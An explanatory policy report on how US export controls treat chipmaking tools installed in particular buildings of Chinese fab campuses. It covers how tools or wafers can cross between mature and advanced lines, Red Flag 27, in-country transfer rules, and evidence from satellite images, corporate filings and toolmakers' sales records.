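# Verifying where chipmaking tools are installed inside Chinese fab campuses

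## What has to be verified in a chip fab

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. An American supplier may need a licence, which it will probably be refused, to send a machine to a factory that makes advanced chips, but it can often send the same machine without a licence to a factory that makes older ones. The two factories may be neighbouring buildings on one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, therefore has to know where a machine is installed inside a Chinese plant and what the plant makes with it. Suppliers also have to know, because they break the law if they knowingly ship to the wrong building.

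### Fabs, campuses and tools

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin round slices that each carry many chips. A fab campus is a site with several fab buildings, often all run by one company or a group of affiliated companies. The buildings may make different products. The Bureau of Industry and Security had such sites in mind when it revised its controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which mentions locations with several production lines at different levels of technology, only some of them advanced.

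Fabs build circuits on a wafer layer by layer, and each layer needs several kinds of tool (a machine that makes or inspects chips). A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. An etcher then uses reactive gases or liquid chemicals to cut the pattern into the material underneath. Deposition tools add films of metal or insulator, and the most precise add less than one atomic layer at a time. Other tools fire ions into the silicon, heat the wafer to repair its crystal structure, wash off particles that could short a circuit, or look for defects. The older generation of scanners, DUV (deep ultraviolet), prints with light of 193 or 248 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The newer generation, EUV (extreme ultraviolet), uses much shorter wavelengths, which allow finer patterns.

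Chipmakers name each generation of their process, or "node", by a length in nanometres, with smaller lengths for newer nodes. But much of the equipment does the same job on old and new lines. Companies made this point repeatedly when BIS asked for comments on its first set of controls. One company noted that the 2022 rule covered machines for depositing tungsten from vapour, which had been used on lines at 90 nanometres and above for more than two decades. BIS narrowed that entry. It dropped another, on tools that deposit thin layers of cobalt, because the wording also described equipment common on 65-nanometre lines. Another comment concerned double patterning, in which a fab patterns the same layer in two passes to make smaller features than the machine was intended for. BIS itself refers to "node-agnostic" tools, and it invited companies to name any front-end tool that is used only for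 older production.

BIS also changed the wording of many entries from "capable of" to "designed for", because the older phrase could cover equipment for production lines that make older kinds of chip. The change avoided restricting ordinary trade, but it also means that an unlisted tool can still be useful on an advanced line.

US export rules can treat the same DUV scanner differently depending on what it will be used to make. The rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if it contains only a small share of American parts. For scanners, the exemption also depends on overlay, the accuracy with which the machine lines up one pattern on top of another. In 2023, BIS cut the permitted American share to zero for foreign-made scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, but only if the scanner was going to advanced-node production and the exporting country had no equivalent control.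 An identical scanner for a mature line kept the ordinary allowance.

### Which chips count as advanced

The thresholds in force in August 2026 are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. A chip is an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it meets any one of these tests:

- For logic chips, such as processors: a non-planar transistor architecture, meaning transistors that stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it, or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less.
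- For NAND memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives: 128 layers or more.
- For DRAM, the working memory of computers: a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. These vias are vertical connections that let a manufacturer stack one piece of memory on another.

The DRAM test has changed most. Until December 2024 it was a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that fabs could greatly increase density without crossing that threshold, by redesigning the memory cell or stacking DRAM in three dimensions. The old test also missed high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM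 that sits beside processors in AI data centres. BIS therefore replaced it with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The next month, BIS amended the definitions again in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the current figures cover more chips. For example, a DRAM chip with a cell area of 0.0022 square micrometres and a density of 0.25 gigabits per square millimetre was outside the December 2024 definition but is inside the current one, so a building that makes it became an advanced facility even if no tools were moved.

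All of these are measurements of the chip. Nobody can read them off the tool that made it.

### Three layers of control

The broadest layer is a list of tools that need a licence for any destination in China. It includes etchers for the newest transistor shapes, deposition tools for the finest wiring, and equipment for making EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. When BIS extended the list in 2023, it judged that the additions had, with limited exceptions, no use outside advanced logic. The rule is a licence requirement, though lawyers and politicians often call it a ban. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse a licence, but it presumes approval for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority. It decides case by case if the tool would not need a licence under the rules on end uses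 and end users, so the destination building can matter even for a tool on the countrywide list.

The next layer of controls depends on where the chips are made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025) requires an exporter to have a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, for developing or producing chips at a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips. The requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export. The Bureau defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts.

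A supplier that knows its goods are going to a chip plant, but does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips, still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS expected this rule to burden Chinese companies that hide their capabilities from suppliers more than those that are open about them. The rule does not cover assembly, testing and packaging when they do not change the chip's technology level. A parallel rule limits the servicing that US persons may do in such buildings.

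The last layer is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS requires a licence to export to. Each entry states the scope of the requirement. Companies had asked BIS to publish a similar list of fabs that make advanced chips, because two suppliers who investigated the same Chinese customer could come to opposite conclusions, and the more careful one would lose the sale. BIS replied that it also preferred to name companies where it could, but that its list would never be complete and suppliers would still have to investigate for themselves.

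In December 2024, BIS added a designation, Footnote 5, for listed entities that it associated with advanced chip production. The designation extends US licensing to certain chipmaking equipment produced abroad with American technology. BIS lifted the facility-based requirement for these entities because their listing already requires a licence for the same goods.

The layers can overlap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) requires an exporter to satisfy every end-use and end-user rule that applies to a party. But verifiers need very different information for each layer. A customs officer applying the countrywide list needs to identify the tool and the country. An exporter applying the Entity List needs to know who is really buying, which can be hard. Only the facility rule regularly makes the lawfulness of a sale depend on which of two adjacent buildings receives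 the tool. Because this is difficult to find out, some proposals would restrict more tools countrywide.

### One building, one facility

The first rule, issued in October 2022, restricted exports to any semiconductor fabrication "facility" that made chips beyond the thresholds, but suppliers did not know whether that meant a production line, a building or a whole campus. Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) applied a definition already in the bureau's regulations. A facility is "a building or outdoor area in which people use an item" that was made, developed or installed for a particular purpose, so each building is a separate facility.

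The question to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a campus where one building did 14-nanometre work and another did 28-nanometre work. BIS interprets the rule as restricting the first building but not the second. If a building contains both kinds of production line, the whole building is restricted, including the 28-nanometre line. Where several buildings share an address or belong to the same legal entity, the supplier must exercise "sufficient due diligence" to ensure that its product is only for unrestricted production. BIS did not specify what evidence would be sufficient. It repeated the answer unchanged in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (January 2023).

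Suppliers would probably struggle to get precise information about the building where a customer would use their products, according to a commentary on the guidance published by the legal site JD Supra.

The October 2023 revision kept the focus on buildings but changed the wording. BIS removed "semiconductor fabrication" before "facility" and replaced "that fabricates" with a reference to places where "production" occurs. Some companies had read the earlier wording as covering only the clean room or the production floor. The new text also covers buildings used for late-stage product engineering or early manufacturing steps, and research fabs that never make chips in volume. The rule still excludes buildings where staff develop chips but don't produce any, because BIS did not want to include offices that design smartphone chips for manufacture elsewhere.

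The definition has not changed since 2022, although in December 2024 BIS added a warning sign for buildings physically connected to an advanced one. A building is a convenient legal unit because it has walls and usually a name, but it is a less natural unit for chipmaking, where production follows the wafer from one tool to the next.

### Four questions

Someone who wants to check a tool sold for a mature line may be asking any of four things:

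1. Did the tool arrive at the customer's site?
2. Which building is it in?
3. Has it stayed there?
4. Which chips does it help to make?

Shipping papers and an installation record can establish that a tool arrived on a campus. Identifying the building requires better evidence, since every fab on the campus may have the same postal address. Showing that the tool has stayed there requires evidence covering the whole period, because a single sighting confirms its location only for that day. Which chips the tool helps make depends on what the owner runs through it, and that can change from one batch of wafers to the next.

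A supplier's legal duty falls mostly at the start of this sequence, when it decides whether to ship, but the tool then works for years. One commenter told BIS that Chinese chipmakers sometimes resell equipment, or an entire production line, to manufacturers of military products, and doubted that the US government could control what happened after shipment. BIS acknowledged the concern and pointed to its licence requirements for in-country transfers (changes in end use or end user within one country), the conditions on its licences, the import certificates that China issues for some licensed goods, and the staff whom equipment suppliers often keep on site. The licence requirements and conditions are legal obligations, but BIS learns nothing from them about a particular tool until somebody reports on it.

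BIS requires such reporting under one narrow scheme, License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility. Created in December 2024, it lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to certain fabs on the Entity List that are not currently producing advanced-node chips. One entity was eligible at the start. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipment, giving the user's name and address, the item, the price and the expected date. It must report the installation of equipment within 30 days, and confirm once a year that nobody is using the installed equipment to make advanced-node chips. If it learns that the use has changed, it must tell BIS within one business day. BIS expected about 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year. The scheme thus requires separate reports on a tool's arrival and its later use, but both come from the company that sold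 it.

A tool's location does not show what it is used for. Suppose a supplier sells a deposition tool for a building that makes 96-layer NAND, which is below the threshold. A year later an official finds the tool in that building and matches its serial number. By then the owner may have started running 128-layer wafers on the same line, in which case the tool is helping to make advanced chips and the building has become a restricted facility. Or the line may still make 96-layer memory while the tool also processes wafers from the advanced fab next door. To find out whether either has happened, the official would need to see production records or the wafers.

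## How tools or wafers can cross between mature and advanced lines

If a campus has a mature building that can receive many foreign tools without a licence and an advanced building that cannot, a tool bought for the mature building can still help make advanced chips. The owner can move it to the advanced building, send advanced wafers to it, or start making advanced chips in the mature building.

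Only some tools are worth diverting from a mature line to an advanced one, because the most sensitive tools need a licence for either building. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a separate category for tools that help to make advanced chips but also, in its view, have legitimate uses on older lines. It decided that these tools did not warrant a countrywide licence requirement. They include some DUV scanners, etchers that cut deep and narrow features, and machines for heating, cleaning and inspecting wafers.

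Wafer size narrows the problem further because a tool set up for one size normally cannot process another. Advanced fabs use 300-millimetre wafers, while many older fabs use 200-millimetre wafers. This is probably why US policy is less strict about 200-millimetre production. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), BIS presumes it will refuse licences for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but decides case by case on items for making 200-millimetre wafers in a 200-millimetre facility. The rest of this section assumes that both buildings use 300-millimetre wafers.

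### Moving the tool

A chipmaking tool has connections to gas lines, chemical drains, pumps and power supplies, many of them under the floor, and it may contain toxic residues. Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016), an article by the relocation contractor NSTAR, describes how a crew takes one out:

1. The crew records the tool's condition, copies its software and collects its last qualification records, to have something to compare it with after the move.
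2. It removes chemical and physical hazards and flushes out any process gases or liquids. The restoration company BELFOR follows an industry guideline, SEMI S12, for this work.
3. It disconnects the tool from all utilities, caps the lines, and labels and packs the loose parts.
4. Riggers, who specialise in moving heavy machinery, take the tool out and crate it.

The receiving building needs work too. *Closing the Loop*, an account of fab building by the construction company JE Dunn, describes contractors preparing the connections under the floor before the tool arrives, hooking it up once it is in place, and then obtaining a safety sign-off. The fab still has to requalify the tool by running test wafers until the results meet its requirements. A move across a campus avoids customs, long-distance freight and perhaps most of the crating, but the tool must still be cleaned, reconnected and requalified.

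Published times and costs are rough, and most come from companies that sell related services. Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, written for the consultancy Deloitte, estimates that installing most tools takes several weeks, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and requires a specialised team from the maker. *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*, by the facilities company ABM, puts the cost of installing leading-edge tools in the millions of dollars. Neither figure includes removing the tool from its old building. Moving smaller tools can also take weeks. Utah Nanofab, a university laboratory, planned in its *Update for Group 1 of Tool Move* (2013) to disconnect two tools on 22 August and hoped to power them up around 10 September, a day or two before they could be used. Part of that wait was for the inspection of a new building.

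Tools that stay in place recover much faster, even from a serious shock. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (2024) had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. If a tool shows no activity for three weeks and its owner cannot point to a repair or an upgrade, it is reasonable to suspect that the tool was moved. This is only a suspicion, because fabs rearrange their equipment for ordinary reasons. *Fab/Subfab Services*, from the supplier UCT, describes replacing or repositioning tools as "not uncommon" during a fab's life.

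An outside observer would have less evidence, because a lorry carrying a tool across a campus would look much like any other delivery. The tools are bulky, but moving one would need only a lorry for an afternoon. A contractor's account published by Business West, a British business network, describes delivering 90 tools to a fab owned by the company Plessey in more than 500 cases weighing over 306 tonnes, or about 3.4 tonnes per tool with packing.

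#### Which tools need their maker

Independent contractors can move many kinds of tool. NSTAR's article describes a project that moved more than 70 process tools from Israel to Singapore, with the same engineers dismantling and reassembling them. In another project, a team removed 100 process and measuring tools from a closed fab in Taiwan. An owner with experienced staff could probably move an etcher or a cleaning tool without telling its manufacturer, although mistakes are expensive. Farah, writing for the toolmaker Applied Materials, warns that pumps shut down for days or weeks can seize and fail to restart.

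Lithography scanners are harder to move. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, offers relocation as a service, according to its *Customer support*. Its installation engineers follow ASML's standard sequences, and it rents out the special tooling required. An owner who wanted to move a scanner without ASML would have to find substitutes for the engineers, procedures and tooling, then restore alignment to within a few nanometres. That would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for a large chipmaker that has run such machines for years.

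Lost production may be a bigger deterrent than the engineering. ASML says downtime on a machine can cost its customer thousands of euros a minute. At €1,000 a minute, three weeks of downtime would cost about €30 million. A planned move would cost less because the fab could reschedule work around it, but the owner would still need a strong reason to move the tool rather than the wafers.

### Sending the wafers to the tool

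Wafers move through a fab in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box. In a modern fab, small vehicles carry the boxes along a track under the ceiling. A vehicle lowers a box to a tool, collects it when the tool has finished, and takes it to the next step or to storage. A batch goes through hundreds of steps this way. Production software tracks every box and assigns it to a tool that is free and qualified for the next step.

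A wafer bridge extends the track into a neighbouring building, and the software then treats a scanner at the far end like any other. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports such a bridge between two SMIC fabs and describes the joined buildings as "effectively one fab" for production purposes.

Moving wafers instead of tools leaves every tool where its owner declared it, so an inspector who checked serial numbers would find nothing wrong. Nobody has to disconnect or clean out the tool, and its maker does not have to visit. The owner does need to load a new recipe, run test wafers and avoid carrying contamination from one product to the other. The arrangement is easy to reverse, since the next box of wafers on the same tool can be for mature chips.

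Moving wafers instead of tools also lets the owner borrow only the steps the advanced line lacks. American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* points out that making advanced chips with DUV scanners also requires advanced etching and deposition, and close coordination between the tools. An owner who moved a scanner might therefore have to move several other machines to get much benefit from it. An owner who moves wafers can leave all the machines in place and send over only the batches that need them.

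The best evidence would be the production software's history of each tool, which lists the batches it processed and their recipes, but the owner holds those records. An outside observer can see a bridge between two buildings but not what travels through it. The bridge can have innocent uses, since the buildings might share storage or a test area, or make different parts of the same mature product.

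Without a bridge, workers can take the wafer boxes across by cart or van. This is slower and risks contamination and breakage, and some steps must follow each other within hours. But wafers are light and the boxes protect them, so the distance between two neighbouring buildings is not a serious obstacle for small quantities.

### Changing what the building makes

The owner can also leave the tools in place and change the product. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said the company was converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to support 3-nanometre production in Tainan, and sharing capacity flexibly among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. In TSMC's *TSM Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), its finance chief listed the cost of such conversions among the factors holding down the company's profit margin.

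The processes in these examples are already advanced. Converting a 28-nanometre line to 7 nanometres is a much larger step. The line would probably need new etching, deposition and inspection tools, but it might not need new scanners. BIS notes that older scanners can make advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes (multipatterning).

Memory fabs can move from mature to advanced production with less change. American Affairs describes memory as a business with no legacy nodes, where companies must keep upgrading towards the newest process to compete. A NAND fab could therefore cross the US threshold just by moving to its next product.

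Conversion is the hardest of the three to hide for long because it usually affects a whole line's output. The fab may order different tools and materials, and its customers eventually sell products that others can take apart. But a purchased chip doesn't show which building on a campus it came from, and it may reach the market many months after the conversion.

### What one scanner is worth

A simple formula gives a sense of the stakes:

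wafers per month = (wafers per hour × hours in the month × uptime) ÷ exposures per wafer

An exposure here means one complete pass of a wafer through the scanner. An advanced chip needs many passes because it has many layers, some of which need multipatterning.

Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi*, a dealer's listing for an older DUV scanner, gives a throughput of 148 wafers an hour. For uptime, the example uses 90 percent, which is ASML's target for its newest EUV machines according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, though an established DUV model may do better. The example also assumes that each wafer needs 30 exposure passes on this type of scanner.

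In a 30-day month, the scanner would complete about 95,900 passes (148 passes an hour × 720 hours × 0.9). That is enough for roughly 3,200 advanced wafers at 30 passes per wafer, about 4,800 at 20 passes, or about 2,400 at 40. These illustrative figures are high for this scanner model because a real scanner also spends time on test wafers and waiting for the next batch, but newer models are faster.

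American Affairs reported an industry estimate that the DUV machines held by SMIC and its advanced subsidiary could support an additional 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. By the formula, that would take about 16 scanners like this one, used for nothing else. One diverted scanner would add around 6 percent to such an operation, provided the advanced line had enough of the other tools it needed. That increase would be useful to a chipmaker but not decisive, so a verifier has more reason to worry about a pattern of diversion than about a single machine.

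By the same figures, a three-week move would lose the owner about 67,000 passes, enough for some 2,200 advanced wafers. Sending the wafers to the scanner loses almost no time, and the owner can do it in small amounts. If the mature building lent a tenth of its scanner's time, the advanced line would gain enough capacity for about 320 wafers a month. That would mean moving roughly 13 boxes a day in each direction, which two people with a van could manage. Lending the whole scanner would mean about 128 boxes a day each way, and an owner would want a bridge to carry that many.

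### Red Flag 27

BIS responded to the bridge problem in December 2024 with Red Flag 27, one of the warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead with a sale. It applies when a customer's building is physically connected by a bridge, tunnel "or other connection" to a building that produces advanced-node chips. Unless the supplier resolves the flag, it must treat the two buildings as a single facility, so it needs a licence to ship to either.

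This reverses the presumption in BIS's 2022 guidance that each building is a separate facility, but only for connected buildings. The only stated way to clear a connected building now is for the supplier or the fab to obtain a written advisory opinion from BIS confirming that the building's production technology falls short of the advanced thresholds.

The explanation that BIS published with the rule refers to buildings connected in a way that allows production to run across them, which would seem to exclude a footbridge for staff. The rule itself has no such limit, and a cautious supplier would follow the rule's text.

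Supplying a mature building that does some of the work on a neighbouring fab's advanced chips was probably already illegal if the supplier knew about that work. Since 2023 the facility rule has covered buildings that carry out only the early manufacturing steps, so a mature building that prints even one layer of an advanced chip is arguably an advanced facility. But a supplier could rarely know about that layer. Red Flag 27 instead depends on whether a bridge connects the buildings, which a supplier can find out from a site plan, its own engineers or a photograph. This is an improvement, although it will also flag some fabs that use their bridges for legitimate purposes.

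It leaves several gaps:

- **Unconnected neighbours.** Two buildings across a street from each other remain two facilities by default. A lorry can move a tool between them and a van can move wafers. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese companies already place unlisted fabs beside listed ones.
- **Later construction.** If the owner adds a bridge after the tools arrive, the flag affects new shipments, including spare parts. It does not bring back the tools.
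- **Conversion.** A mature building with no neighbour at all can start making advanced chips. The ordinary facility rule then applies, but only to suppliers who know about the change.
- **Stale opinions.** An advisory opinion concerns what a building makes when BIS considers the request. The facts come largely from the company that wants the answer, and the fab can change its process afterwards.

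### When a move counts as a transfer

Red Flag 27 is about sales. Once the tool is in China, the relevant legal question is whether its owner has made an in-country transfer, which can need a licence just as an export does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. CustomsMobile's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016), a copy of the regulations checked in February 2026, has the same wording.

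The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) described an in-country transfer as the conveyance of an item within a single foreign country. The current definition does not mention movement, so moving a tool does not by itself count as a transfer, and an owner can transfer a tool that stays in place.

In the December 2024 rule, BIS gave the example of a supplier that exports a tool to a warehouse in China, after which the tool's owner installs it in the fab that was the intended end user at the time of export. BIS stated that this is not an in-country transfer, because neither the end user nor the end use has changed. Patel and colleagues had complained in October 2024 that companies could deliver tools to a warehouse and then move them into any fab, restricted or not. BIS's statement does not permit that, because the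 example covers only installation in the intended fab. However, the intended fab is hard to prove, because inspectors can learn it only from the paperwork or the people who arranged the sale, not by examining a crated tool.

BIS's example leaves open how to treat a move between two buildings of the same company, which depends partly on who the "end user" is. If the company is the end user, a move next door does not change the end user. But BIS describes a production facility as the end user in its warehouse example, and Red Flag 27 uses the term the same way, which suggests that a building can be an end user by itself. The table applies the definition to the likely cases. Only the first row's answer comes from BIS, and the others are inferences from its wording.

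| What happens to the tool | New end user? | New end use? | In-country transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from a warehouse to the fab intended at export | No | No | No |
| Goes from a warehouse to another company's fab | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Goes from the mature to the advanced building, owned by two companies in one group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goes from the mature to the advanced building of one company, to make advanced chips | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
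| Goes from the mature to the advanced building of one company, to make the same mature chips | Arguably | Arguably | Probably |
| Goes from one mature building to another of the same company | Arguably | No | Probably not |
| Stays in the mature building but starts processing advanced wafers | No | Yes | Yes, read literally |

Common ownership does not remove the need for authorisation when a group moves tools between buildings run by separate companies. ICPA's *Intra Company Transfer* (2009), a paper from an association of trade-compliance professionals, noted that businesses had to seek authorisation for transfers between their branches or subsidiaries within one country. The paper was written under the earlier definition, but two subsidiaries still count as separate users.

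The least certain case is a tool that moves into the advanced building but keeps making mature chips. The facility rule restricts every production line in an advanced building, including the older ones. BIS could therefore argue that the tool's end use changed when it entered the building, even though an engineer would say it hadn't.

An owner who moves a tool next door to make advanced chips has probably made a transfer that needs a licence, and so has an owner who leaves it in place and brings the advanced wafers to it. This applies only to tools under US jurisdiction, which may exclude a Dutch or Japanese machine with little American content. Where US law applies, it can cover deals that take place entirely inside China. LexBlog describes a settlement in which BIS treated deliveries by local Chinese suppliers to a SMIC construction site as in-country transfers.

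The law is less useful for detecting a transfer, because the person best placed to report it is usually the one who made it. When BIS revised the definition in 2008, a commenter objected that the transfer rules were unenforceable. BIS replied that it had officers at embassies who carried out checks, and that anyone who knows an item has been involved in a violation may not service it. That ban could matter more than a fine to an owner who has secretly moved a scanner, because the machine will eventually need parts and expertise from its maker.

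## Satellite images, company records and sales data

Outsiders need the owner's permission to enter a Chinese fab, but they can photograph it from above, look up its shareholders, ask its suppliers what they sold to it, and take apart the chips it makes. Analysts, journalists and a committee of the US Congress have used all of these methods. They have found unlisted fabs beside listed ones, and large sales of tools that either kind of fab could use. They have not publicly traced any tool from a building that was allowed to have it to one that was not.

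### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

The most direct outside evidence concerns a wafer bridge between two SMIC buildings, which Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October 2024. According to them, one building is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips for AI, while the other officially runs only older processes and is allowed to import most foreign tools.

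Satellite images taken over time can show that the bridge exists and roughly when it went up. But the roof hides the automated track, so information about the track has to come from someone who has worked in the building or helped build it. The claim that advanced wafers use the bridge is inferred rather than observed. In support of it, Patel and colleagues reasonably ask whether readers really believe that the two fabs share nothing.

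The article does not name the two fabs, which makes the claim hard to check, and no independent source appears to have confirmed or disputed it. About five weeks after the article, BIS introduced its warning sign for connected buildings. The agency was clearly worried about such bridges, but it named no site. A year later McGuire (2025), who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, warned Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that SMIC's unlisted fabs might divert equipment to its restricted ones. His testimony does not mention a bridge.

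### Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen

Patel and colleagues also used satellite images to look for unlisted fabs next to listed ones. Their main example involves Huawei, which designs some of China's leading AI chips and is itself on the Entity List. In Shenzhen, they found an unlisted start-up, Pengjin High-Tech, building a clean room across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips that BIS listed in December 2022. Pengjin works with gallium nitride, a material for power and radio chips. The analysts place it in a network of fabs that Huawei controls, and they estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. They also found a fab belonging to another company, Pensun, beside one of SMIC's.

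The images show where the buildings stand and how far construction had got, but not what tools were ordered or delivered. Patel and colleagues say only that Pengjin was free to import nearly all Western tools, not that it had done so. Pengjin's stated business is gallium nitride chips, which manufacturers have mostly made on wafers smaller than 300 millimetres. If it ordered a large set of 300-millimetre tools, its suppliers would therefore have good reason to ask why.

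Company filings can help identify a fab's owners. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about toolmakers' sales to China, draws on Chinese corporate records. According to those records, one investment company owns PXW, the chipmakers SwaySure and PST, and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The city of Shenzhen, not Huawei, owns that investment company, so the committee's case that Huawei directs the group depends on press reports and unnamed sources as well as filings. A common owner makes it easier for two fabs to share tools, but a city government can also own companies that have little to do with each other.

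The *Financial Times* investigated three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, in 2025. Its reporters relied on satellite images, people familiar with the matter and visits near the sites, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. They noticed that the factories shared a distinctive style. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* compares images from 2022 and April 2025, and describes the two plants next to Huawei's as "presumably" run by partners. TrendForce, a market research firm, names the operators as SiCarrier and SwaySure. The images are good evidence of rapid construction, but readers have to trust the unnamed sources about Huawei's role and what the plants make.

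McGuire told Congress that Huawei's unlisted fabs often stand across the street from listed ones, including PXW and SwaySure. He also names Jing Peng Hi-Tech, which is probably the company that Patel and colleagues call Pengjin. The accounts agree, but McGuire cites no source and may have drawn on their work.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 entities to its list, including SwaySure and PST. Pensun appears to be another name for PST, so exports to at least one of the previously unlisted neighbours in the satellite pictures probably now need a licence. By the time it was listed, PST had become one of the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers, according to the committee.

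### McGuire's list of unlisted fabs

McGuire attached to his testimony a list of companies he thought BIS should add to the Entity List. It includes three of China's best-known chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT (DRAM) and YMTC (NAND), and several less familiar companies.

| Group | What McGuire says is unlisted | His concern |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao, Wuhan CXT and others | Huawei can develop chip production outside the controls |
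| SMIC | New fabs at Jingcheng (Beijing), Lingang (Shanghai) and Xiqing (Tianjin), and others | Work "well below" 28 nanometres, and diversion to restricted SMIC fabs |
| CXMT | The parent company and sites in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai | Controls are harder to enforce without a listing |
| YMTC | Unnamed affiliates and subsidiaries | They help YMTC, which is listed, to acquire equipment |
| GTX Semiconductor | The company itself | Its founders created it to get round controls on its listed parent, ICRD |
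| Huali | The parent company and fabs in Shanghai, Chengdu and elsewhere | Development of a 7-nanometre process |

The SMIC entry matters most for verification because it concerns fabs that the company describes as mature. McGuire says that evidence suggests otherwise, but he doesn't give the evidence. His wording also leaves open whether the fabs count as mature under US rules, which set the threshold well below 28 nanometres. If one of these fabs made 22-nanometre chips with flat transistors, his description could be partly right and the fab would still count as mature.

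Published descriptions of the sites support SMIC's account, but they come largely from SMIC. When the company announced the Lingang fab, it planned to make 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres and older nodes, according to eeNews Europe's *SMIC plans for 9 billion Shanghai wafer fab*. Liang and Li, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, treat the Beijing, Lingang and Xiqing fabs as part of China's expansion in mature chips. An equipment list might not show whether SMIC's account is true either. Modern 14-nanometre tools usually make 28-nanometre production more efficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*, so a company planning to make only cheap 28-nanometre chips might buy much the same machines as one secretly planning to make more advanced chips.

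CXMT's status, for example, was already known, but the government had not listed the company. *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the United States held back from adding CXMT and more than 100 other entities to the Entity List. The committee found that four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and that all five sold to an unrestricted sister company in Beijing with the same ultimate owner.

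#### Two Hua Hong plants

McGuire's warning about Huali has held up best. Huali is the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. In March 2026, four months after his testimony, Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its Shanghai plant, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong*, citing the same report, adds that research at a site called Fab 6 had begun in 2025 with support from SiCarrier, and that Huali hoped to reach a capacity of several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026.

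In April the Commerce Department sent letters telling several American suppliers to stop shipping tools and materials to two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and one called 8a. US officials believed the plants might be involved in making China's most advanced chips (TrendForce, 2026). The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) reports that Huali's website described Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometre plant and did not mention 8a. Hua Hong did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

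The case shows that a company's public description of a building can be poor evidence of what happens inside. But the reporters learned about the 7-nanometre work from unnamed people, not from photographs or company records. The work may not have involved moving any tools, since an owner can develop a new process with equipment it bought for an older one. If the research did begin in 2025, at least three months passed before the letters went out.

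### What the toolmakers sold

Sales records are the best outside evidence of what Chinese fabs have bought. The House committee requested them from five toolmakers that together hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In February 2025, the committee criticised Lam in a press release, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), for failing to disclose sales information. By October, it said all five had cooperated.

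The figures cover the companies' fiscal years from 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the figures were accurate. It cites the underlying documents only as "on file", so nobody outside the committee can recalculate its totals.

The committee uses "restricted" to describe companies on any of three US government lists and their known affiliates. Of the three, only the Entity List controls exports. The other two concern investment and links to China's military, so a supplier may not have needed a licence to sell to a company the committee calls restricted. The committee did not look for illegal sales and says it does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

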